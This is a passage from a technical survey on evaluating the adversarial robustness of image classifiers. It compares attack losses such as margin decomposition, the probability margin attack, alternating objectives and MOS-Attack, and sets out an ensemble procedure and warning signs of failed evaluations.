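Only part of the 28-point gap on adversarial interpolation is due to the decomposition. Margin decomposition starts each stage with steps of twice the budget, while PGD used small, constant steps. APGD with the DLR loss also starts with large steps and reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 52.87%.

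Ma and colleagues ran a cleaner test with SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs at random nearby images. They changed only the loss and kept the number of queries the same. The two-stage loss raised the attack's success rate from 24.8% to 40.3% against adversarial interpolation, from 28.2% to 45.6% against feature scattering and from 37.9% to 48.8% against sensible adversarial training. Imbalance therefore weakens attacks on these defences, whatever the step size.

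More restarts are a poor substitute. On adversarial interpolation, 100 restarts of 400 steps each only reduced robust accuracy to 70.70%.

AutoAttack did better than a single run of margin decomposition on all 17 defences. When Ma and colleagues combined their attacks into an ensemble of the same size, the results differed from AutoAttack's by at most 0.4 points. Imbalanced gradients are therefore a serious problem when using one loss, but a small one if the set of attacks is already varied.

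Xie and colleagues used the probability margin in the same two-stage procedure, with 25 steps in the first stage, and called the result the probability margin attack (PMA). It beat the logit version on all 29 classifiers they tested, by 0.01 to 0.55 points. PMA's robust accuracy was never more than 0.37 points above AutoAttack's, and in a timing test on one classifier, PMA took about 3% as long. That makes it a good choice for an evaluator who can do only one run.

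### Changing the loss during a run

Another way to find a better starting point is to begin with a different loss. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD with cross-entropy for 50 steps and then with the margin for another 50. Al-Najjar and Jelasity later applied a similar idea in their hybrid APGD, which uses only one gradient from cross-entropy.

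Antoniou and colleagues compared the alternating attack with 100 steps of either loss alone on 25 adversarially trained classifiers, and it was stronger on every one. It lowered robust accuracy further than the better single loss did, on average by about 1 point on CIFAR-10, 0.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 2 points on ImageNet. It needs no extra gradient steps, so it adds almost no computation.

Combining losses helps only if they are different enough. Switching from cross-entropy to the DLR loss worked as well as switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss, but switching from the margin loss to the DLR loss changed the result by at most 0.06 points compared with using the margin loss alone. The margin and DLR losses both concentrate on the strongest competing class. Using all three losses in turn was hardly better than using two, perhaps because each was then used for only a third of the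 steps.

### Optimising several losses at once

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, optimise eight losses together. They include cross-entropy, the margin, the DLR loss and four formulas that came from automated searches for better losses. One altered image can rarely maximise all eight, so the attack works on a set of K altered versions of the image, δ_1 to δ_K, and solves

maximise min over i of max over k of f_i(δ_k)

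For each of the eight losses f_i, the attacker takes the highest value across all versions, then tries to raise the lowest of these eight values. Different versions can therefore specialise in different losses. The attack replaces the maximum and minimum with smooth approximations so that every version has a useful gradient.

The attack used 50 steps on 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers and five ImageNet ones. With five versions of each image, its success rate was 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points higher than that of APGD with cross-entropy and five restarts. Almost all of the gain came from using more losses rather than from optimising them jointly. Eight separate runs of APGD, one per loss, gave success rates within 0.2 points of the joint attack on every classifier.

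The main saving is in computation. Five versions need 250 passes through the network and back, compared with 400 for eight separate runs. Guo and colleagues estimate this theoretically and do not report running times.

Choosing the losses well can save more computation. Most successful images scored highly on all eight losses, so many of the losses were redundant. Guo and colleagues used three of the searched formulas and three versions of each image. On the four classifiers they tested, this smaller attack came within 0.1 points of the full attack. The same procedure with the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses was about two points weaker.

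### A procedure for an evaluator

These results suggest the following order for a white-box evaluation:

1. Run APGD with the margin, computed from the logits. Check the label after every step and keep any misclassified image.
2. Attack the remaining images with an objective of a different kind, such as MIFPE or the probability margin. The DLR loss is too similar to the margin to be a good second choice.
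3. Run targeted attacks on the images that are left, aiming at the nine most probable wrong classes or at the classes that MALT selects.
4. Run a gradient-free attack, such as Square Attack, on the images that still survive.
5. Count an image as robust only if the classifier labelled it correctly to begin with and every attack failed.

PMA could replace the first two steps. Attacking only the remaining images saves time and doesn't change the final count.

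Suppose an evaluator tests ten images. The classifier mislabels image 10 before any attack, and the attacks have these results when the evaluator runs each of them on all the other nine:

| Attack | Images broken | Robust accuracy from this attack alone | Robust accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 50% | 50% |
| MIFPE | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 50% | 40% |
| Targeted runs | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 40% | 30% |
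| Square Attack | 1, 7 | 70% | 20% |

Only images 8 and 9 withstand all four attacks, so the evaluator should report a robust accuracy of 20%. The strongest single attack would have given 40%, and averaging the four would have given 52.5%. Square Attack is by far the weakest of the four, but it breaks an image that the others missed.

The evaluator should also report how many new images each attack broke. If the last attack still broke a new image, as Square Attack did here with image 7, more attacks might lower the figure further.

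Xie and colleagues measured this on ten CIFAR-10 classifiers by adding 16 attacks to PMA, one after another. On nine of the classifiers, all 16 together lowered robust accuracy by only 0.10 to 0.28 points. On the tenth, another mixed classifier, they lowered it from 68.43% to 67.07%, a full point below AutoAttack's result. So even a standard set of attacks can miss errors on an unusual classifier.

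The most useful single addition to PMA was targeted runs, which lowered robust accuracy by up to 0.52 points. Adding PGD with plain cross-entropy instead lowered it by at most 0.03 points. PMA with targeted runs gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 29 classifiers, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in about a quarter of the time.

### Warning signs

Some patterns in the results suggest that an attack has failed for reasons other than robustness:

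| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The loss rises but few labels change | The loss rewards changes that don't help any one competitor overtake the true class | Track the margin as well, and minimise it directly |
| Many entries of the gradient are exactly zero | The classifier is so confident that rounding erases the gradient | Use the margin, or rescale the logits |
| A gradient-free attack breaks images that gradient attacks could not | The gradients are misleading | Run more gradient-free attacks, and find the part of the network responsible |
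| One objective does far better than another | The scores have an unusual scale or shape, or the code has a fault | Inspect the logits and gradients, and add objectives of other kinds |

The loss rises even on robust images, so the evaluator has to check the margin too. If cross-entropy rises while the margin stays level, the attack is probably raising the scores of classes that are too far behind the correct class to overtake it.

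Average loss is an especially poor guide to robust accuracy. Suppose two ten-class classifiers face the same attack on ten images. The first ends with a cross-entropy of 0.6 on every image, which is below log 2, so all ten are classified correctly. The second ends with 0.05 on eight images and 2.8 on the other two, which are misclassified because 2.8 is above log 10. Both average losses are 0.6, but the robust accuracies are 100% and 80%.

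*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) recorded every step of PGD on two small networks that classify pictures of clothing, one adversarially trained with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. After 20 steps, their average losses were close, at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%.

The losses came from attacks with a budget of 0.1, and at that budget the robust accuracies were also close, at 72.98% and 75.26%. The comparison therefore shows only that similar losses at one budget can occur alongside a 60-point difference in robust accuracy at a larger one.

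Durgule found that the step at which each image was first misclassified distinguished the networks more clearly than the loss did. An evaluator can also use this record to check whether an attack ran long enough. If images are still being misclassified for the first time in the last few steps, the attack was too short.

**Zero gradients.** Extreme confidence can hinder attacks even when they don't rely on exact gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that very overconfident text classifiers appeared to gain two to three times as much robustness as ordinary adversarial training provides. Some of these classifiers had only had their scores rescaled, which never changes the predicted class, so every adversarial example remained.

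If a gradient-free attack succeeds more often than a gradient-based one, that is strong evidence of a problem with the gradient-based attack, because it has more information to work with. Croce and Hein found this when they tested k-winners-take-all. The opposite result is much weaker evidence that the gradient-based attack is working well. Ma and colleagues ran the standard checks for misleading gradients on four defences with imbalanced gradients, and all four passed. On one of these, adversarial interpolation, PGD succeeded on 27.5% of images, compared with 23.1% for a one-step attack, 24.8% for the gradient-free attack SPSA and 10.9% for adversarial images made on another network. PGD always succeeded when the perturbation size was unlimited, and trying 100,000 random perturbations per image found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed. Margin decomposition still raised the success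 rate to 54.9%.

Measured robust accuracy can depend on the objective the attack uses. Antoniou and colleagues tested a defence that gives some training images more weight than others, and measured a robust accuracy of 66.67% with cross-entropy and 60.40% with the margin. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes the defence's apparent robustness to this weighting and shows that rescaling the logits gives PGD a stronger gradient. A large gap between objectives can also come from a mistake in the attack, such as the missing sign function that Tramèr and colleagues found.

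Two objectives can give similar results that are both wrong. On adversarial interpolation, PGD gave 73.05% with cross-entropy and 73.12% with the margin, and both figures were more than 36 points too high.
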